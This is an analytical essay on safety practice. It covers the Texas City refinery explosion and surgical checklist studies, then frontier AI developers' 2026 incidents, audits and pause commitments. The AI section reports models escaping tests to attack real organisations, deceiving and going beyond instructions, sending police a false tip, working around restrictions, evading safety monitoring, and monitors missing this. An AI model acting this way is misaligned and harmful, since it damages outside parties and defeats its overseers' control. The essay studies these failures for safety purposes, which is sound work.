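Staff can understand and trust a safety programme aimed at the wrong danger. On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a distillation tower and overfilled it. Flammable liquid overflowed through a vent stack, formed a cloud and exploded. The blast injured more than 170 people and killed 15, all contractors in or near temporary trailers close to the unit.

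BP's safety work had significantly reduced its rate of personal injuries, such as falls, cuts and burns. The company paid for an independent panel, the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), which examined all five of its American refineries. James Baker, a former US secretary of state, led the panel, and its 11 members included Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA. The panel's main conclusion, according to CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*, was that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence of process safety, which means keeping dangerous materials from leaking, burning or exploding.

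Personal injuries and major process accidents have different causes. Handrails and gloves prevent personal injuries, while process safety depends on working alarms, inspected pipes and enough trained operators. Suppose a refinery has 40 minor injuries a year and a 1 in 50 annual chance of a major explosion. Managers run a campaign that halves the injuries, and pay for it by postponing maintenance, which doubles the chance of an explosion to 1 in 25. The injury statistics will make the campaign look like a great success, and in 24 years out of 25 no explosion will reveal the added risk.

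Managers choose such measures because injuries are frequent enough to count every month, and a site manager can be rewarded for reducing them. Process failures need indirect measures, such as overdue inspections, alarms that fail when tested, and small leaks. Texas City had warnings of this kind. Operators had also let the liquid rise too high in most earlier startups of the same tower, but BP had not investigated these events as near misses.

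The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, asked BP to adopt new indicators, improve incident reporting and appoint a director with expertise in process safety. These were sensible requests, but people in the industry continued to confuse low injury rates with process safety. Hours before the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in April 2010, managers from BP and the rig's owner visited it and praised its crew for seven years without a lost-time injury.

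### One checklist, two results

The Nimrod, Cruise, Boeing and Texas City cases are known because something went wrong, so they cannot show how much safety a firm loses by adopting a practice superficially. There are data on this from surgery, where teams use a 19-item checklist from the World Health Organization. They go through the items aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. They confirm, for example, the patient's identity, the site of the operation and whether the patient has had antibiotics.

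*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) describes the introduction of a surgical safety checklist at hospitals in eight cities, from Seattle to Manila. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) covers 101 hospitals after the province began requiring them to report publicly how often they used a checklist.

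| | Eight cities | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Cases before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% fell to 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65%, not a significant change |
| Complications | 11.0% fell to 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82%, not a significant change |

Haynes and colleagues found that deaths fell by nearly half and complications by more than a third in the eight cities. Ontario's results are consistent with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. They rule out a fall in deaths as large as the eight cities had, but not a smaller, useful one. A 20% reduction would have prevented about 140 deaths per 100,000 operations.

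Superficial use is one explanation for the checklist's apparent failure in Ontario. In the eight cities, researchers coached local leaders, who then taught the surgical teams through lectures, written materials and direct guidance. Observers found that the share of patients who received all six of the safety steps they tracked rose from 34% to 57%. Ontario had no common coaching programme, and the study there relied on hospitals' own reports of nearly 100% checklist use. But a nurse can tick every box without the team stopping to talk. In an editorial accompanying the study, Lucian Leape, a surgeon and pioneer of patient safety, argued that the checklist had probably failed in Ontario because teams were not really using it.

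The two studies also differed in ways unrelated to sincerity. Ontario's patients were at much lower risk, so there were fewer deaths to prevent. Half of Haynes's hospitals were in poorer countries, where the death rate fell from 2.1% to 1.0%. At the richer sites it fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a drop that could have been due to chance. Haynes's team looked for complications as they occurred, whereas Urbach's used administrative records, which miss many of them. Neither study had a comparison group, and staff in Haynes's eight cities may have taken more care because they knew observers were watching.

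A later study, *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (Haynes, Edmondson and colleagues, 2017), compared South Carolina hospitals that completed a programme to help them introduce the checklist with those that didn't. The programme was open to all of them. In the 14 that completed it, the death rate within 30 days of inpatient surgery fell from 3.38% in 2010 to 2.84% in 2013, while in the other 44 it went from 3.50% to 3.71%. Hospitals that finish a voluntary programme are probably better managed than those that don't, so the coaching may not explain the whole difference. Together, the studies suggest that how a hospital introduces the checklist matters a great deal, but not that superficial use explains the whole gap between Ontario and the eight cities.

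### Can a ritual become real?

Some researchers think critics dismiss symbolic adoption too quickly. A firm that announces a safety policy for show has to hire people to run it, and those people may believe in it. Employees can also cite the policy when they challenge their managers.

András Tilcsik (2010) documented such a change in *From Ritual to Reality*, a study of a government agency in a post-communist country. Its senior officials adopted new budgeting rules for appearances and went on allocating money as before. But to keep up appearances, they had to hire people who could apply the rules. These recruits took the rules seriously, and as they became more numerous and influential, the agency began to allocate money according to the rules.

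Some evidence points to the same process in safety. Boeing's compulsory training was academic in its first year, but by the third it used realistic scenarios. The company also trained volunteers to explain the safety management system to their own work groups, and the expert panel praised this as a way to spread the system. In surgery, Ontario's researchers compared three-month periods before and after the checklist's introduction, which may be too short for habits to change. *Reducing surgical mortality in Scotland by use of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* (Ramsay, Haynes and colleagues, 2019) examined 15 years of national records. The death rate among surgical patients fell from 0.76% in 2000 to 0.46% in 2014, and it fell fastest while hospitals were introducing the checklist. The death rate among patients who did not have surgery showed no similar trend.

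However, Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national patient safety programme, so its adoption may never have been merely symbolic. By contrast, members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, showed no benefit after several years without outside checks. In the agency Tilcsik studied, the change came from new people with the skill and influence to apply the rules. A few years of practice help a firm that has such people, but may only make other firms better at producing the documents.

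Symbolic adoption can also do harm while people wait for real competence to develop. Haddon-Cave thought safety cases had given people a false sense of security. The Nimrod's operators might have examined the hot pipes more closely if they had not had a document showing that someone had already done so.

### Tests that an outsider can apply

An inspector, investor or new employee can look for evidence that is hard to produce without doing the safety work, since they cannot see whether managers mean what they sign.

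To judge whether an analysis changed a design, an inspector can take the list of hazards for the finished product and note how the firm dealt with each: by altering the design, adding a safeguard, warning the user or explaining in writing why the risk was acceptable. Some hazards deserve only an explanation, but if nearly all of them received only that, the analysis probably had no influence. The inspector can also check dates, because an analysis that engineers finished after they had settled the design cannot have shaped it.

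Delayed launches, such as Aurora's postponement of its driverless trucks, are easier to find. If a competent review has a 10% chance of finding a problem serious enough to delay any given launch, the chance that 20 launches in a row go ahead on time is about 12%, and for 40 launches it is 1.5%. A firm with such a record of on-time launches may have excellent engineers who solve problems early, but it should then be able to name features that it dropped or postponed along the way. A firm may also blame safety for a delay that had another cause, so the inspector should ask for the written objection and check that it came before the decision to delay.

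To check whether bad news reaches the people who can act on it, an inspector can pick one real incident and find out when the first person knew about it and when someone with the power to act did. At Cruise, contractors were watching within five seconds, but the crisis team took six hours to establish what the car had done. The inspector should also find out what happened to the person who raised the alarm. OceanGate would have failed this test in 2018, when it fired David Lochridge after he raised safety concerns. Don Ruhmann, Boeing's chief aerospace safety officer, said in November 2026 that managers who rely only on dashboards and reports risk losing touch, because difficult information usually surfaces first on the factory floor. He also said that employees will keep speaking up if they feel heard, respected and protected (Reuters, *Boeing to stay close to factory floor for tough safety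 information*, 2026). A rise in reported near misses can therefore be a good sign, and a sudden fall may mean that people have stopped reporting.

Audits should find faults, since every complex organisation has them. A series of clean reports suggests that the auditors are checking only that documents exist. A firm can test its reviewers by planting errors in a copy of a safety case before they read it. If they catch seven of ten planted errors, they are catching about 70%. If they also find 14 real errors, this implies that the document has around 20, six of them still unfound. The true number is probably higher, because people can plant only the kinds of error they already know to look for.

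## What frontier AI developers have adopted so far

In the summer of 2026, several frontier AI developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. That September, one of them cancelled a new model's launch because of how the model behaved. Outsiders can now compare what these companies write about safety with what they do. The leading American developers have stopped work for safety reasons and changed their methods after incidents, but discovered some of their worst incidents months after they happened.

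### Grades for published practice

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It collected public documents, sent the companies a survey and gave the evidence to seven outside experts, who graded each company from A+ to F in the domains they knew.

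| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management, developed the index's criteria for safety frameworks. The experts judged whether a company looks for risks systematically, sets measurable thresholds for the risk it will tolerate, has safeguards to match and makes clear who is responsible for each risk. They found that even the more complete frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear decision-making authority. OpenAI's leaders could override its Safety Advisory Group.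 At Google DeepMind, it was unclear which internal body could halt a release without the executives' agreement. xAI had thresholds but no procedure linking a breach to a release decision.

None of the three Chinese companies (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek) had published a safety framework, but Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud still scored higher overall than the American company xAI and the European company Mistral, which came last. The experts attributed much of the Chinese companies' scores to Chinese regulation. Z.ai was the most open of the three and the only one to answer the survey.

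The index has weaknesses as a measure of safety engineering. The institute can't verify what companies tell it, and it admits that its focus on documents may undervalue safety culture. Some indicators also give companies credit for things that don't involve finding hazards, such as answering the institute's own survey and endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence.

A bigger weakness was that the experts graded how thoroughly companies tested their models but had little way of knowing whether the tests themselves were safe. Using evidence the institute collected up to 3 June 2026, they ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broad testing and its use of outside testers. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

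### OpenAI holds back a model

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond its instructions without checking back. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), people had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. The faults affected this main selling point because a model that works alone has to stop and ask before it goes beyond its instructions.

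This is strong evidence that safety tests can stop a launch at OpenAI, because the company dropped a product close to its launch date and gave specific reasons. But it confirmed the decision only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it, and it is not clear who made it. Jain's explanation does not show that she could have stopped the launch against the chief executive's wishes. OpenAI's loss was also limited, since it had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the market by November.

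In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the two-week pause, which was meant to give the company time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. OpenAI later reported that it had held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, after setting stricter requirements.

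OpenAI's new rule on alarms may matter more than either pause, because it applies every day. When monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The people who want to continue must therefore show that it is safe. By contrast, after the Tempe crash, Uber gave its employees only the right to request a halt. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers, which suggests that the company isn't doing it just for appearances.

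Withholding a model from customers doesn't prevent harm from its use inside the company, and the Hugging Face incident happened during internal testing. In July, the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before its staff used a model widely. By the time it released GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI had introduced an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended and can block its internal use.

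OpenAI made these changes while losing experienced people. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports the departures of Johannes Heidecke, the previous head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought more researchers would have left if OpenAI hadn't paused.

### Promises to pause

OpenAI decided on its pauses at the time, whereas a commitment made in advance is meant to bind a company even when stopping is expensive. But in February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitments to pause unilaterally from its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or withdrawn such pledges. Some companies now make a pause depend on what their competitors do.

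The argument for such a condition is that a company that stops alone does not remove the danger, because its competitors continue and the least careful of them may take the lead. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* distinguished pacing inside a company, which means choosing safety over speed when they conflict, from pacing across the industry. Anthropic says it practises the first and wants the second as soon as possible, through a lawful and verifiable arrangement between governments and companies.

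The index's experts called the retreat a "moving goalpost" and said it had undermined safety frameworks throughout the industry. In November, a statement organised by the non-profit Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organisers cited the February decision. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the statement also accused Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI the company itself warns about.

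If every AI company will pause only when the others do, none will pause first. Britain's offshore regulator avoided this problem because every oil company had to meet the same rule, whatever its competitors did. The AI companies' proposals also do not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide, according to the Future of Life Institute.

Some pauses still happened in 2026 despite the weaker promises. In mid-August, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. These halts were short and partial. Neither company has had to stop indefinitely while its competitors carried on, which is the situation where a binding promise matters most.

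### Tests that reached real systems

Anthropic has published the most detailed record of how a frontier AI developer handles incidents. It measures its models' hacking skills by asking them to retrieve secret data from a fictional organisation's computers. The models run without their usual safeguards against hacking so that the tests show what they can do. In tests built by an outside partner, Irregular, Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the models did have access, and some attacked real organisations.

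Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the company to search its own records.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems |
| From April | Three other Claude models did the same in separate incidents |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident |
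| 23 July | Anthropic began reviewing its records and stopped all its hacking tests |
| 24 July | It identified the three later incidents |
| 27 July | It notified Irregular and began contacting the three affected organisations |
| 30 July | It published an account |
| August | It found records that its review had missed, including those of the January incident |
| 9 September | It disclosed the January incident and revised its explanation |

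Anthropic published its account six days after finding the first three incidents, but the earliest of those had gone unnoticed for about three months and the January incident for about seven. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed either, and Anthropic had trouble reaching the third. Nobody at Anthropic had known about the incidents, whereas staff at Cruise knew what the car had done and the company kept it from regulators.

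Anthropic's earlier monitoring was unlikely to find events this rare. The company says it watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs in its July review. A random 1% sample of those runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six, and even a 10% sample would have missed them all more than half the time.

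After finding the January incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. Anthropic reported that the search found all four known incidents and no others as serious. The known incidents tested the search much as planted errors can test a firm's reviewers. A search that caught only half of such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time, so this one was probably better. But the people who designed it already knew what those four looked like, which made the test easier to pass.

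In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed less serious cases in which Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around restrictions to reach data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal, briefed the White House and notified each agency. In one case from July, a model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026).

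The UK government's AI Security Institute had similar trouble after deliberately giving Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking test, which was its standard practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the test that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the institute counted 19 such actions across its tests, two of them by an OpenAI model. The institute has since stopped giving models internet access by default.

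Meta had also reported an incident by 10 August, less than two weeks after Anthropic urged other developers to search their records. Google's became public in September, when *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Indian Express, 2026) reported that Gemini had entered three companies' systems. Both Meta and Google confirmed that their models had entered real organisations' systems, but outsiders can't learn from confirmation alone how long an incident went unnoticed or what the company changed. Anthropic published a dated account, so its critics can work out how slow it was.

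### An explanation that did not last

In July, Anthropic said that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models. It reasoned that the models had been told they were in a simulation and had believed it, since they repeatedly wrote this in their reasoning. One model stopped its attack when it realised its target was real, which Anthropic took as a cautiously hopeful sign.

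By September, Anthropic had withdrawn much of this explanation. Its researchers had rerun the models from partway through the incidents, changing the evidence the models saw. When they made it clearer to Claude Mythos 5 that the systems were real, the model acknowledged that it might do harm but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The model that had stopped by itself in the original incident continued its attack in most reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

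Anthropic concluded that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue and were willing to risk harm to complete a task. It also admitted that it should not have relied so heavily on what a model said it believed. This correction made Anthropic look worse, and few of the organisations in earlier cases corrected themselves so quickly and publicly.

Anthropic has not found a single root cause for the incidents. It suspects that flawed training tasks contributed, because a model can learn to cheat if cheating earns a reward. To test this, it trained a model on 80 tasks where models had cheated or could have. In simulations, that model attacked other organisations' systems and tried to get around safety monitoring, while Anthropic's released models did not behave as badly. The test shows that such tasks can cause dangerous behaviour, but not that they caused the incidents.

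Anthropic knew about the problem with training tasks before the incidents. By the spring of 2026, it was creating tasks faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to the tasks for about a month, flagged more than 10% of them for problems, and reinstated the flagged tasks only after fixing them. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated checks as false alarms.

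That spring, it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old work. This was a smaller version of Microsoft's halt on Windows and is good evidence that safety work could take priority over products. But the effort overlooked the tests, especially those run by outside partners, a gap similar to the one in Uber's safety work before the Tempe crash.

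### What Anthropic changed

| | At the time of the incidents | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation from the internet | Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the connection was open | Testers should verify the isolation before every evaluation |
| Instructions to the model | Stated that there was no internet access, without limiting where to search | State which targets and actions are allowed, and tell the model not to use the internet |
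| Monitoring of hacking tests | Mostly reviews of a sample afterwards | Software that blocks a suspicious action, ends the test and alerts a person |
| The task | Sometimes had a target the model could not reach | Testers should confirm that the task is possible |

Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to these practices, and says it follows them too. Several of the practices improve the design of the tests, which matters more than adding a new policy document. For instance, checking that a task is possible removes one reason for a model to look elsewhere for a solution.

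At first, the rule against internet access covered only hacking tests and allowed exceptions. In October, after the cases involving government websites, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, as KFBK News Radio's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026) reported. American oil companies often corrected a fault on one platform without checking the others. Anthropic, by contrast, extended its correction to other kinds of test, though only after a second set of incidents.

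The speed of a response also matters. In one of the spring incidents, malicious software that Claude published was online for about an hour, and 15 outside systems ran it. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting a possible problem, then allows up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. A similar incident could therefore be over before anyone paused the model. Anthropic's new software is meant to block the action before it happens, which is safer if the software detects the danger.

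Anthropic tested its new monitoring on records of the incidents. The software that blocks actions reliably caught the behaviour, but a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's mistaken argument that everything was simulated. The same bad reasoning could therefore lead a model to misbehave and its monitor to miss it. Brake engineers have to rule out this kind of shared failure when they add a backup.

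### Outside auditors

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed that independent auditors with access to confidential information should verify developers' safety claims. Auditors would examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally and how it makes decisions, and would report how much confidence their conclusions deserve using four AI Assurance Levels.

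| Level | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and mainly assess particular systems | The best current practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
| 2 | More confidential information, less reliance on the company's word, and a view of risks across the company | Proposed near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 and 4 | Auditors take progressively less for granted; at level 4 they can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

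Even the proposed goal for the leading developers would therefore not rule out that a company had deceived its auditors. An audit can also go out of date within days, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them, whereas Boeing's reviewers could return months later to the same procedures and factories. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change.

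There are too few AI auditors. The work requires expertise in AI testing, safety, security and governance, and Brundage and colleagues expect that some organisations will have to form groups to cover all four. They call for an accreditation programme and a body to supervise auditors, and warn that growing too quickly could turn auditing into a box-ticking exercise. They also want alternatives to the usual arrangement in which the company pays its auditor. Several contributors work for organisations that already assess AI systems and would benefit from more demand for audits, though the proposed rules would also constrain those organisations.

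METR's investigation of four Anthropic incidents is the closest anyone has come to such an audit since then. Under an agreement for an initial eight weeks, METR gained access to records from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information with it. That is far more access than a company's report provides, but a level 2 audit would examine the whole company rather than four incidents.

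While assembling material for METR before the investigation started, Anthropic found the records that its July review had missed, which contained the January incident. Without an outside investigator to prepare for, the company might have gone on believing that it had found everything.

In October, Anthropic published its assessment of the British test alongside an independent report on the AI Security Institute's website. The institute is a better judge of Claude than Anthropic is because it doesn't answer to the company. But it set up the test and chose to allow internet access, so it is less well placed to judge that decision.

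### A new discipline or an old one

AI companies argue that they have to invent much of their safety work. Anthropic calls alignment "unsettled science" and says nobody yet knows how to build tests that give a representative picture of a model's behaviour in use. It had not foreseen from its own tests that Mythos 5 would behave so badly. According to Axios, OpenAI is rewriting its safety framework, most of which dates from 2023, when many of the dangers it covers were still theoretical.

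An Anthropic experiment supports this argument. Researchers recreated part of the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, where that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, but only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether they would attack a real system. Engineers don't have this problem when they test brakes, because being tested doesn't change how a brake works.

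Critics reply that the companies failed at things other industries learned long ago. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had left one another notes on a message board for months without the company knowing. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that watching such records closely was "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI replied that it had always monitored its models closely, but only in the work it considered most dangerous.

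Anthropic's incidents support the critics even more clearly. Carmakers and their suppliers agree in writing on who will do each test. Anthropic and Irregular had a misunderstanding about whether their test was connected to the internet, and neither checked. Isolating the tests as intended would have required no new science, and Anthropic itself believes it would have prevented the incidents.

The Hugging Face incident is a harder case because OpenAI's models escaped from an environment that the company had meant to seal. A single barrier was not enough to contain them. Older industries also avoid relying on one barrier, but they rarely have to contain a product that searches the barrier for weaknesses. The nearest precedent is software security, but attackers there normally start on the outside.
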